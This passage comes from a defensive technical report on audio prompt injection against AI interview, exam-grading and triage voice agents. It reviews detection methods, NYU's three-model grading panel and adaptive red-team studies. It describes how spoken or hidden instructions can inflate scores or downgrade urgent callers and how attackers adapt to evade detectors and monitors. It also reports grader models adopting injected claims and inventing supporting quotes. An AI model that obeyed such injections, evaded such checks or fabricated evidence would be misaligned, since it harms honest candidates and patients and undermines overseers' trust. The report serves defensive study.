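A second person talking under the answer produces no unusual distortion, so the operator needs a different check. Liu and colleagues built one to stop the second-voice attacks described earlier. It separates the recording into a main voice and a possible second voice, and blocks the request only if the second is loud enough, appears to come from someone else and contains meaningful words, not just laughter or stray sounds. To compare the speakers, it converts each voice into a list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds. To check for words, it transcribes the second voice.

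This method doesn't need an earlier recording of the user, so it suits an interview with a stranger. Across 11 models, the average success rate fell from 56.2% to 18.8% for commands in a dialect and from 42.3% to 20.4% for commands at an altered speed.

The false alarm rate depended on the kind of background sound. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with recordings from each of six places. The check wrongly blocked none at a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and, as mentioned, 35% in a small meeting. Background conversation therefore causes far more false alarms than other noise, and a candidate beside a busy road should have little trouble.

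The same separation step could count the speakers in an interview, but a count of two means only that somebody else spoke. On a triage line, the second speaker may be an interpreter or a parent, and blocking their voice could remove the most accurate account of the symptoms.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the speaker comparison by replaying the user's own voice or using a good clone of it. A candidate who speaks the injection herself needs neither a replay nor a clone, because the recording contains only her voice.

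Another approach is to train the audio model to ignore bystanders. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning, but point out that recognising the intended speaker does not establish what that speaker is allowed to tell the system to do. Assessment agents have this problem because the candidate is the intended speaker.

### Detecting ultrasonic commands

An ordinary filter cannot remove an ultrasonic command once the microphone has turned it into audible speech, so a detector has to use other evidence. EarArray, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues review, compares how much the sound weakens between several microphones, since ultrasound fades differently from speech. NormDetect learns how energy in normal recordings is spread over time and frequency, and flags departures from that pattern. MicGuard is designed to find traces of the high tone that carried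 the command.

All three depend on the device and the type of attack. A test centre can choose its microphones and test the detector on them. An employer interviewing people at home has to accept whatever laptops they own, and the call usually carries only one audio channel, so the employer can't compare the sound from different microphones.

Separating the voices also helps here if the command overlaps with someone's answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it cut one ultrasonic attack's success rate from 81.6% to 34.0% and a second high-frequency attack's from 70.6% to 2.3%.

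### Warning the model and watching its attention

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. The easiest was to add a warning to the model's instructions, with examples of normal and manipulated requests. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points, even though the attackers had computed the recordings for a model without the warning.

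Next, the researchers asked the model to compare its own reply with the user's request and report any mismatch. It detected 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It missed nearly all the attacks that made it refuse a request or say it couldn't hear, since such replies can look normal. An undeserved "strongly recommend" would also look normal from an interview grader.

A third defence hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85 on the scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even at its best setting, a threshold that missed 21% of attacks would also flag 21% of honest recordings.

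Monitoring attention worked much better. Chen and colleagues subtracted the model's attention to the user's request from its attention to the audio across the model's layers, then trained a simple classifier on a few numbers summarizing the result. The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its flags were correct.

They then tested an adaptive attacker who shifted the model's attention less strongly. The classifier caught only 69% of these attacks, and 90% of its flags were correct. The weaker shift also lowered the attack success rate by up to ten percentage points. Suppose an attack normally works 80% of the time and the classifier catches successful and failed attempts equally often. The share of attempts that both succeed and escape detection would rise from 0.80 × 0.07, or about 6%, to 0.70 × 0.31, or about 22%. An attacker who instead optimised directly against the classifier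 might do better.

The share of correct flags would also be lower in a real service. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the original figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if attacks occurred in 1% of interviews, only a third of the flags would be correct.

The operator also needs access to the model's weights, or at least its attention scores, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. A grading model is supposed to attend closely to the candidate's answer, so anyone using this method would have to retrain the classifier on honest interviews.

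### Training and adjusting the model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacked audio while it is still learning. The developer looks for weights θ that

minimise the average of max L(f(x + d; θ), c), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here c is the correct output for recording x. At each step, the developer computes the most damaging perturbation within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct output. If finding each perturbation takes ten gradient calculations, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual, but the finished model runs at its normal speed.

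*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of this method. Alexos and colleagues trained a speech model on synthetic harmful requests, which made it safer than standard training did. An attacker can still compute new perturbations for the retrained model, and the training offers little assurance against changes that are larger than ε or of a different kind. Wang and colleagues warn that the method can also make a model less useful on ordinary requests. Nobody appears to have tested it on a system that grades spoken answers.

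Other methods adjust a model while it runs. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons that reacted most to adversarial noise and replaced their activity with that from a clean or noise-reduced copy of the recording. They report that their adjustments made two audio models up to 99% robust to jailbreaks with almost no loss of usefulness. Without a defence, the attacks worked 76% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the model and the voice.

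*SARSteer* (2025) instead pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusal. On Kimi-Audio, an attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request succeeded 58% of the time without SARSteer and 10% with it. For an attack that adds a computed string of text to the request, the rate fell from 14% to 6%, or from seven successes to three in a sample of 50.

A guard model, which screens the input before the main model answers, is easier to add to a product. Feng and colleagues tested one, VoiceShield, against a defensive prompt on ten openly available audio models. In their strongest attack, they tried up to 20 versions of a spoken request, varying features such as accent, emotion and speaking rate.

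| Defence | Average attack success rate | Success rate of the strongest attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield added only 0.14 seconds of delay, but changing how the words were spoken almost completely defeated it. The prompt worked better but led to refusals of nearly half of all harmless requests, which no exam board could accept.

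AudioGuard, a newer system, checks the sound and the transcript separately. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) report in *AudioGuard* that it was 15% more accurate than Gemini 3 used as a guard, with about half the delay. They built it to moderate content such as sexual sounds and imitations of celebrities, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects attempts to raise a score.

The same limitation applies to most dedicated defences for audio language models, which teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes one, ALMGuard, which relies on the finding that models use some frequency bands to judge safety and others to understand speech. But "recommend this candidate" is not a dangerous request, so a model could become excellent at refusing to explain bomb-making and still accept a false scoring rubric.

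### Which honest speakers the checks flag

Most of these checks treat instability or disagreement as a sign of attack, but the same signs appear when speech is hard to recognise because of an accent, a stammer, a cheap microphone or a noisy room.

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* comes closest to measuring how false alarms relate to recognition errors. Among unmanipulated recordings of single words, the recogniser had correctly identified only 40.4% of those the detector wrongly flagged, compared with 92.7% of those the detector passed. These figures imply that the odds of a false alarm were about 19 times higher for a word the recogniser got wrong than for one it got right.

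If a recogniser makes more mistakes with some group of speakers, a detector like this will probably flag that group more often. No published test of these defences appears to report false alarms separately by accent, stammer or type of microphone. Liu and colleagues usefully break down their results by location, but not by group of speakers. Feng and colleagues warn that safety may vary with accent, age and other features of speech, but they measured refusals, not false alarms, and used synthetic voices.

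Small differences in false-alarm rates add up over an interview. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of one candidate's answers and 5% of another's. If each interview has 20 answers and the errors are independent, the first candidate has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰) and the second has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). If two flags ended the session, the second candidate would still have a 26% chance of having the interview cut short, compared with under 2% for the first.

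Keeping one threshold for all speakers is safer than loosening it for those the recogniser understands badly, because an attacker could mumble to qualify for the looser one. The response to a flag should then be mild, such as repeating the question or asking a person to listen. Having to repeat every third answer is still a burden for someone who stammers, so the operator should count these requests by group as well.

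### Why a clearly spoken injection gets through

A candidate might say in her normal voice that the employer has changed the scoring rules. The transcript stays the same when software changes the audio slightly, and a second recogniser produces the same words, so neither comparison reveals a problem. Checks for a second speaker or ultrasound also find nothing. A model trained on attacked audio will correctly recover her words, because it was trained to recover what people really said. Attention monitoring might flag her claim if the model treats it as an instruction, but Chen and colleagues tested the method only on computed perturbations.

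These checks test whether the sound is genuine, and in this case it is, so none of them has malfunctioned. The problem is what the system allows the spoken words to affect.

A guard that judges content can catch some spoken attacks. VoiceShield cut the success rate of openly spoken jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but the rate for requests disguised in a story fell only to 16.2%. Guarding an interview would be harder, because a false claim about scoring may contain nothing harmful and an honest candidate might ask about the scoring rules in similar words.

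The table rates each defence against four attacks. The ratings are judgements from the evidence above, and some combinations remain untested.

| Defence | Injection in the assessed person's own voice | Second voice | Adversarial perturbation | Ultrasonic command | If the attacker knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the audio and comparing transcripts | No | No | Good for cascaded systems, poor so far for audio language models | No | Simple changes fail, while rebuilding the speech forces a louder attack |
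| Comparing different recognisers | No | Little | Good when whole sentences change, weak for single words | No | The attacker must fool every recogniser |
| Separating the voices | No | Good, with many false alarms near conversation | Little | Partial, if it overlaps with speech | A replay or clone of the speaker's voice can defeat it |
| Detecting ultrasound | No | No | No | Good on tested devices | Uncertain for new methods |
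| Monitoring attention | Untested | Untested | Good, if the operator can see inside the model | Untested | Misses rise from 7% to 31% |
| Training on attacked audio | No | Only if training includes bystanders | Partial | No | New or larger perturbations may work |

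## Limiting what a manipulated agent can change

Neither audio checks nor warnings to the grader stop every attack, so an operator should assume that some will succeed and build the system so that fooling one part of it changes as little as possible. The best-documented example to learn from is an oral exam at New York University (NYU). One of its designers, Panos Ipeirotis, told the student newspaper WSN, "This was not about cheating," but several of the exam's design choices still limit what an attacker could achieve.

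### The NYU oral exam

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final exam of an undergraduate course on managing AI products. Voice agents examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes.

A separate agent ran each phase. One checked the student's identity, one asked about the student's project, and one discussed a business case from the course. Each agent received a few facts about the student, but nothing the student had said in an earlier phase. In the spring, each student also got a personal link, which made the spoken identity check largely redundant. But a student can pass the link on, so it shows only who received it.

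Three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, then graded the transcript. Each first worked alone, giving 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria and supporting its scores with quotes from the transcript. Each then received the other two models' scores, reasons and quotes, with the models' names removed, and revised or defended its own scores. Finally Claude, acting as chair, produced the grade and feedback from all the assessments.

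Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement between the graders with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and the usual standard for good agreement is 0.80.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Alpha before the graders read each other | 0.52 | 0.65 |
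| Alpha afterwards | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Scores on which all three agreed, before | 29% | 49% |
| Scores on which all three agreed, afterwards | 74% | 86% |

Most of the remaining disagreement came from Gemini, which graded more leniently than Claude and GPT-5. Staff therefore review an exam if Claude's and GPT-5's scores differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini's score is more than two points from their midpoint. In the spring, this rule flagged one of 37 exams.

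Alpha measures consistency, and consistent graders can all be wrong. If an injection added three points to every grader's score, the graders would disagree as much as before. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they have not shown the grades to be correct. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the autumn exams, but only as an informal check.

### Rules in code instead of instructions

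In the autumn, the instructions listed eight cases and told the agent to pick one at random. It picked the case about the property company Zillow in 6 of the first 7 exams. After staff removed that case, the agent picked one on predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams over two days. Students could have told each other which case to prepare.

In the spring, a program drew the case at random and gave it to the agent. All eight cases came up, and the most common appeared in 8 of 37 exams. Because the agent doesn't choose the case, a student also cannot talk it into giving an easier one, although nobody had reported this attack.

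Compound questions were harder to eliminate. The instructions forbade asking two questions at once, but the agent did this in 31% of the turns in which it asked a question. In the spring, a program detected these turns and prompted the model to write a single question instead, and the share fell to 11%. The case draw worked better because code made the decision, whereas the model still had to write the new question.

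A rule that a model breaks this often with cooperative students will not stop an attacker. Code should therefore control everything with a definite answer, such as which topics the interviewer must cover, how many attempts a person gets and which scores are possible.

The public version of the system, NYU Stern's *Viva*, fixes each student's topics before the call, but the examining model decides when to close a topic. A persuasive student might therefore get it to move on early from a topic they are weak on. Requiring a minimum number of answered questions per topic would prevent this. If a call drops, the student can restart the unfinished topic without using up an attempt. This is fair to students with bad connections, but it may let others hang up on a hard question and hope for an easier one. The graders should receive both parts of the call, and staff should see how often each student's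 calls dropped.

Any instructor can open an account without approval, set an exam and take it as a preview. A student who did the same could privately test how the three graders respond and see the reasons for each score. Checking that new users are teachers would make this harder.

### One sentence, three graders

Ipeirotis and Rizakos discuss three kinds of dishonesty: rehearsed answers, live coaching by an AI, and a helper in the room. They argue that a student who has rehearsed enough to answer unpredictable follow-up questions has learned the material, but they admit they cannot fully prevent coaching. Their discussion of dishonesty does not cover injection, although the examiner's instructions include it among the security topics to ask students about.

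The grading instructions in their appendix do not tell the graders to ignore commands in a student's answers either. (The appendix does not include the instructions for the discussion or the chair.) They do tell the graders that the examiner had serious design flaws, and to give students the benefit of the doubt when it changed or combined questions. This was a reasonable correction for real faults, but it makes the graders more likely to believe a student who falsely claims that the examiner malfunctioned, because they already expect it. It would be safer for the program that detects compound questions to mark the affected turns, so that the graders need not rely on the student's account.

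Having three graders helps less than it seems to, because all three receive the same transcript. Li and colleagues tested written answers using models from the same three companies, though not the same versions. The table converts their average score changes to NYU's 20-point scale, for graders whose instructions warned about injection.

| Text added to the answer | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
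|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written commands and false rubrics | +2.1 | +6.4 | −0.6 |
| Invented examples of graded work | +2.4 | +4.1 | +2.4 |

The invented examples raise the scores that GPT and Claude give by the same amount, so comparing those scores does not reveal the manipulation. However, the examples take too long to read aloud in most exams. Hand-written commands are short enough to speak, but they create a 7-point gap between the scores that Gemini and Claude give, which should be easy to detect.

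Discussion between the graders could hide an attack. At NYU, it closed 67% of the usual gap between Gemini and Claude in the autumn and 81% in the spring. Suppose the graders would have given equal scores without the attack, and discussion shrinks the gaps caused by the attack in the same proportion. The difference between Claude and GPT would fall from 2.7 points to between 0.5 and 0.9, and Gemini's distance from their midpoint would fall from about 5.7 points to between 1.1 and 1.9. Both are below NYU's limits, so staff would not review the exam. If the graders settled on their average, the student would gain about 2.6 points.

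The discussion might instead expose the attack, if Claude pointed out the command and the others then disregarded it. Nobody appears to have tested this. However, a grader that quotes the injected sentence as evidence repeats it to the other graders and also passes it to the chair. A fooled grader may also write its own argument for a high score, which the others receive as another grader's reasoning. In one example from *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a judging model adopted a misleading statement that the researchers had added after the question. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that debating models develop a collective bias once their tendency to conform passes a threshold.

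Models also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ρ was 0.56, so three judges were worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models were worth about two. When all nine agreed on how two sentences were related, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. These are ordinary errors, and an attack could produce more or less agreement. They still show that a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

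The main evidence that panels resist injection comes from Maloyan and Namiot, who report that their simplest command succeeded against a mixed panel of five models 18.7% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the same command succeeded against each of the five models they list between 30% and 67% of the time. If the models failed independently, it would succeed against a majority of them about 49% of the time. The panels' use of the median for numerical scores might explain part of the difference, since the median can move by less than the two points Maloyan and Namiot counted as a success. But they also report results for panels of seven models, although they list only five.

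### Making the graders fail separately

An operator can let graders discuss their scores and still use their initial disagreement by saving the first scores and flagging exams where those differ widely. At NYU this would have flagged almost no exams in the spring, when the graders' first scores differed by two or more points on only one of 185 criterion scores. In the autumn they differed that much on 11% of 180, which could have sent more than half the exams to staff. An operator whose graders disagree that often should first improve the rubric, or measure each grader's usual leniency and subtract it before comparing scores.

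Adding a grader that works differently also helps. For the Estonian school essays, Karjus and colleagues built a statistical scorer from 108 measurements, such as the number of spelling corrections, variety of vocabulary and sentence length. On punctuation, spelling and formatting, it came closer to the human scores than the language models did. It cannot follow an injected command because it only counts features of the text. But it also cannot judge an argument, and a student could fool it with rare words, so it is best used to flag suspicious scores. For example, a person should review the essay if a language model gives it top marks for vocabulary but the counts are ordinary.

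Simply adding more language models is less reliable, because a model can make different ordinary mistakes from the rest of the panel and still be easier to fool. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But Li and colleagues' hand-written attacks succeeded 95% of the time on one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, even with a warning.

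Requiring quoted evidence for each score also helps, because a sentence demanding full marks does not show that the student understands anything. NYU's graders already quote the transcript. Code should also confirm that each quote is genuine and comes from the student's answer to the relevant question. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang et al. (2026) used three models to judge whether attacks had worked. In early runs, one of the models invented supporting quotes for most of the successes it reported. Li and colleagues noticed that fooled graders' written reasons often mentioned following an updated instruction, which a second program can search for. Neither check catches a false but relevant claim, such as invented work experience.

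NYU separates the interviewers by phase, but every grader receives the whole conversation, so a student needs to inject a sentence only once to reach them all. If an exam instead had five answers worth four points each, and each answer were graded without the others, one injected sentence could add at most 4 points out of 20. A student who repeated it in every answer would be more likely to be noticed. The Estonian graders scored nine criteria separately but received the full essay each time, so the added sentence reached all nine. The drawback of grading answers separately is that no grader can detect contradictions between them.

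Fooling the chair could also change the grade, even if all three graders were right. Code could instead take the median of the graders' scores, and a model could still write the feedback. One fooled grader could not then push the result above the higher of the two honest scores, but two fooled graders could. NYU would lose little accuracy, since the chair's total was on average within half a point of the mean of the graders' revised scores.

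### What the interviewer may know and do

The operator should assume that a determined candidate can extract anything in the agent's instructions, and leave out the rubric, model answers, pass mark and other people's details. In the autumn, NYU's examiner instructions contained the main points of all eight cases and short descriptions of all eight team projects. The spring version gave the agent only the case it had to discuss, so a student who extracted its notes would have learned the main points of just that case. It would be safer still to give the agent prepared questions and keep the expected answers for the grader. But the agent's follow-up questions would then be less probing, and probing questions also make cheating harder. An operator has to choose between these two protections, and could reasonably give an exam agent more notes than a job interview agent.

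The interviewer should also have only the permissions it needs to ask questions and record answers. It does not need to write scores, open other candidates' files, send email or reject anyone. If it suspects an attack, it should save a note for staff and continue the interview, because otherwise a bystander's attack could get an innocent candidate disqualified.

The interviewer's words can influence the grade too. In NYU's autumn script, the interviewer said "Solid defense" to every student before moving to the next phase and ended with brief feedback on the exam. The transcript sent to the graders included these remarks, which could look like an expert's opinion. A student might also try to elicit more praise. The interviewer should use neutral phrases, and the operator can remove any closing feedback before grading.

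### Fixed rules for urgent symptoms

On a triage line, the most dangerous manipulation makes an urgent caller sound routine. Clinicians can limit it with a short list of symptoms that always send the caller to a nurse. Code applies the list, and the model can only add urgency:

final urgency = the higher of (urgency under the rules, urgency chosen by the model).

The agent asks about each listed symptom in fixed words before any free conversation. It might ask whether the caller has trouble breathing, or has a fever while on chemotherapy. A yes, an unclear answer or silence sends the call to a nurse, and only the nurse can then lower the urgency. The caller cannot cancel the transfer by playing down the symptom, a tactic that swayed the triage chatbots described earlier.

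Speech recognition is still a weak point, because it can mistake a yes for a no. Callers could avoid it by pressing a key to answer, though some will need to speak. Repeating the answer back also helps. The rule cannot help a patient who denies a symptom out of fear, or whose relative denies it for them, so the model should still be able to send a call to a nurse for any other reason.

In a hypothetical example, a triage line receives 1,000 calls, 50 of them urgent. Of the urgent callers, 45 report a listed symptom, as do 190 of the other 950, so the rules send 235 calls to nurses. A manipulated model can then misdirect at most 5 urgent callers, compared with 50 if it made every decision. A longer list might protect those 5 too, but it would send more routine calls to the nurses and make urgent callers wait longer. Clinicians have to decide how long the list should be, and the line needs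 a plan for when no nurse is free.

Rules like these also make exaggeration easy, which a clinic should usually accept on the costs assumed earlier.

### Random checks by people

Reviewing flagged exams cannot reveal an attack that leaves the graders in agreement. Staff therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged exams, so that nobody can learn how to avoid selection. NYU Stern's public system lets instructors do this, and by default it holds all grades until the instructor releases them.

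A small course should check a larger share of its exams than a large one, starting with students just above the pass mark. Suppose 2 of 37 exams contain a successful injection that raised no flag. If staff check five exams at random, they have only about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the two. With 1,000 exams and the same share of injections, 50 checks give them about a 94% chance of finding at least one. They would still miss most of the other manipulated exams, but they would know what to look for and could search every transcript for similar wording.

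The reviewer should listen to the audio and give a score before seeing the models' scores. At NYU, the instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Those models may well have been right, but evidence from a manipulated model could be just as persuasive.

Listening to all 37 spring exams in full would take about 19 hours, which would remove much of the saving from automation. Listening to five would take about two and a half hours. Reviewers should not pick exams by length, since the shortest autumn exam, at nine minutes, earned the highest score.

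### Keeping the recording

A reviewer can detect some attacks only by comparing the audio with the transcript, for example when a recogniser transcribes a phone notification as words. The operator should keep the audio as the recogniser received it, because a cleaned-up copy may lack the sound that caused the error. The operator should also keep the transcript, each grader's first scores, the instructions and the exact model versions. NYU changed its version of Gemini between the two terms, so rerunning an old exam on the newer version might not reproduce the original grade.

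Students in NYU's first two groups recorded themselves with a webcam. Such a recording helps if the call fails, but it is weak evidence against a student, who could edit it before handing it over. The public system now stores the audio of spoken exams itself and logs every time someone opens or downloads a recording. An employer or exam board should keep recordings at least until the deadline for appeals. A clinic may need to keep them longer, because the harm from a wrong decision can take time to appear.

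### Second interviews and appeals

A flag is a reason to look again but rarely proof, especially when it comes from a detector that wrongly flags people who use speech devices. If the recording doesn't settle the matter, a second interview lets an honest candidate clear her name. It should cover the same skills with new questions, and a person should conduct it, or at least listen live. The second interviewer should not know the first score.

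No published study appears to have measured how well second interviews separate honest candidates from manipulators. A lower second score is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest candidates' scores vary too. Suppose an honest candidate's interview scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 20-point scale. The difference between two interviews has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of honest candidates would score at least two points lower the second time.

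The operator should decide in advance that the second score replaces the first, regardless of which is higher. If candidates could keep the better score, some would trigger a flag deliberately to get another chance. This rule also lets the operator correct a doubtful result without accusing anyone of cheating.

Appeals catch different mistakes. Two of NYU's 73 students asked for a regrade, and neither got a higher score. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say the quoted evidence was too specific to dispute. But if the speech recogniser mistranscribed an answer, the quote will be wrong. Regrading the same transcript may repeat the mistake, so whoever decides an appeal should listen to the recording.

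For comparison, two people independently graded every essay in the Estonian upper-secondary exam, yet Karjus and colleagues report that 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 led to higher scores. An operator that rejects every appeal should therefore check whether its reviewers are reconsidering the answers. Students whose scores are too high have no reason to appeal, so appeals will almost never uncover a successful attempt to inflate a score.

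## Testing an agent and reading the result

Candidates rarely appeal a score that is too high, so an operator has to look for manipulation by attacking its own agent. The basic method is to give the agent the same answers with and without an attack. The tester needs both results because an agent makes mistakes and scores inconsistently even when it isn't under attack.

### From a decision to a comparison

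The tester first chooses which of the agent's decisions to test, such as whether a hiring agent recommends a candidate who should fail. The tester then writes down what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, what counts as a successful attack and which result would keep the agent out of use. Ideally, the tester does this before the first call, because a bad result makes it tempting to redefine success.

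Next, the tester collects honest recordings of known quality. Real people answer the questions, and at least two experts score each answer without knowing the agent's score. The set should include weak, borderline and strong answers, since an attack has little room to raise a score that is already high. The choice of honest material can greatly change the result. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) hid instructions in scientific papers that language models were reviewing. GPT-4o mini raised its scores for 96% of the low-scoring papers from one conference, but for 26% of those from another.

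The speakers should resemble the agent's real users, including people with strong accents, speech devices, cheap microphones and noisy homes. Synthetic voices are cheaper, but *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, cautions that synthetic personas are no substitute for a population of speakers. Collecting real speech is practical. Another suite, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), uses only audio of people speaking in uncontrolled surroundings.

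The tester then makes an attacked version of each recording that differs from the original only in the attack. For a spoken injection, the same person records the extra sentence in the same session, along with a harmless sentence of the same length to show whether any added speech changes the score. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found a possible example of this effect when they attacked 13 models that were reviewing papers. One small model, Tulu 3, raised its scores by about 7.2 points out of 35 in response to several quite different attacks. They suspect that it fell back on a default verdict without processing the content of the attacks.

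Every version has to go through the full live path, from the calling software and codec to the recogniser, the interviewer, the grader, the pass mark and any human reviewer. Clean audio files give a misleading picture of how an agent behaves on a call. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a text model completed 85% of simulated callers' tasks, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions.

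The tester should save the audio, transcript and score from each stage to find out where an attack took effect. According to *Voice Agent Prompt Injection Testing*, a guide from the voice agent testing company Hamming, a transcript can look harmless even when pauses, repeated pressure or background speech changed what the agent did.

Finally, the tester compares the attacked runs with the clean ones, and the clean ones with each other. Suppose 100 recordings should fail, and the agent correctly fails 94 of them. When the tester runs those 94 again without an attack, 3 pass. With the attack, 17 pass. Chance probably accounts for about 3 of those 17, so the attack itself changed closer to 14 decisions, or about 15% of the 94.

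### What each measure hides

Write sᵢ for the score of recording i without the attack and s′ᵢ for its score with the attack. The average score shift over n recordings is

(1/n) Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ).

The average hides how unequal the gains are. The sentence that raised Estonian essay scores by 6.43 points on average raised one essay's score by 16. The average can also hide losses, because gains offset them. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, invented expert endorsements lowered one model's scores by almost four points on average.

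The share of decisions changed is the share of recordings whose outcome the attack changes. It depends on the pass mark and on how many recordings score close to it. The tester should count changes in each direction separately, because some matter much more than others. Sahoo and colleagues propose a weighted score in which turning a rejection into an acceptance counts for more than a small rise in score. This is sensible as long as the tester also publishes the unweighted counts, because the weights are a matter of judgment.

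The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. It doesn't show how large the effect was, how many attempts each attacker had or how many different methods worked. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study that compared two automated attackers. The one that kept reusing what had already worked succeeded more often than the one that explored (45.5% against 40.0% of attempts), but it found fewer distinct weaknesses (24 against 81). *AUTOPI* recommends also reporting coverage, the share of known techniques that worked at least once.

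The detection rate is the share of attacked recordings that a check flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, and it can fall sharply when the kind of attack changes. In Li and colleagues' grading experiments, a detector called OSS-Guard caught 95.8% of hand-written attacks, 6.5% of automatically revised ones and 3.3% of the sets of invented examples. A vendor that had tested only hand-written attacks could truthfully report a 96% detection rate, even though the detector missed nearly all attacks of the other two kinds.

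A defence can harm honest users by changing their scores, wrongly flagging them, repeating questions or causing delays. The tester measures this harm by running the clean recordings with the defence on and off. Li and colleagues averaged the size of the score changes, ignoring direction, so one student's gain could not cancel another's loss. An average can still hide serious harm to a small group, such as people who use speech devices.

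Combined measures such as the judgment robustness index are convenient for ranking models, but they should not replace these five figures.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters an agent

A developer can keep adjusting a defence until it stops every attack on a known list, but attackers will then try something else. Even a new list can be too easy a test if its attacks weren't designed to get past the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a common test with this problem, in which researchers develop attacks against an undefended model, then switch on the defence and count how many still work.

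*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attackers. The automated attackers generated attacks, scored the results and revised the best attempts. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

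Two of the defences resemble the warnings to graders described earlier. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

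Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, the detector that worked best for Li and colleagues' graders. The adaptive attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% against three other detectors. The attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, but a student would not. The low success rates in the grading experiments are therefore a reasonable estimate for students who copy a known trick, but not for an attacker who can practise against the detector.

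Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models. Every defence failed more than half the time once attackers with white-box access designed their text to beat it. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary requests, so their results can't show which defence is best overall.

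None of these experiments involved speech or grading, and the attackers had far more computing power and feedback than a candidate would have in a single interview. The results show that these defences give no guarantee, but not how many candidates would get past them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

In an adaptive test of a voice agent, the operator describes every defence to the testers and lets them revise their attack after each call. Some of the testers should be people. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, compared with 69% for the automated search. Human callers were also better than synthetic ones at getting past identity checks in *Aegis*. A person should also check the attacks that a model judges successful, because the model can be fooled.

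Testers should spend some attempts on each technique, or they may abandon one that needs more work. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 adaptive attempts in 60% of scenarios. That fell to 36% when the attacker used only one technique, which imitates a new turn in the conversation. The spoken equivalent is faking the end of an answer, as described earlier.

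### The 2026 injection competition

The security company Gray Swan hosted a large public test of this kind, with support from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, says such contests are a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages. To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from its user.

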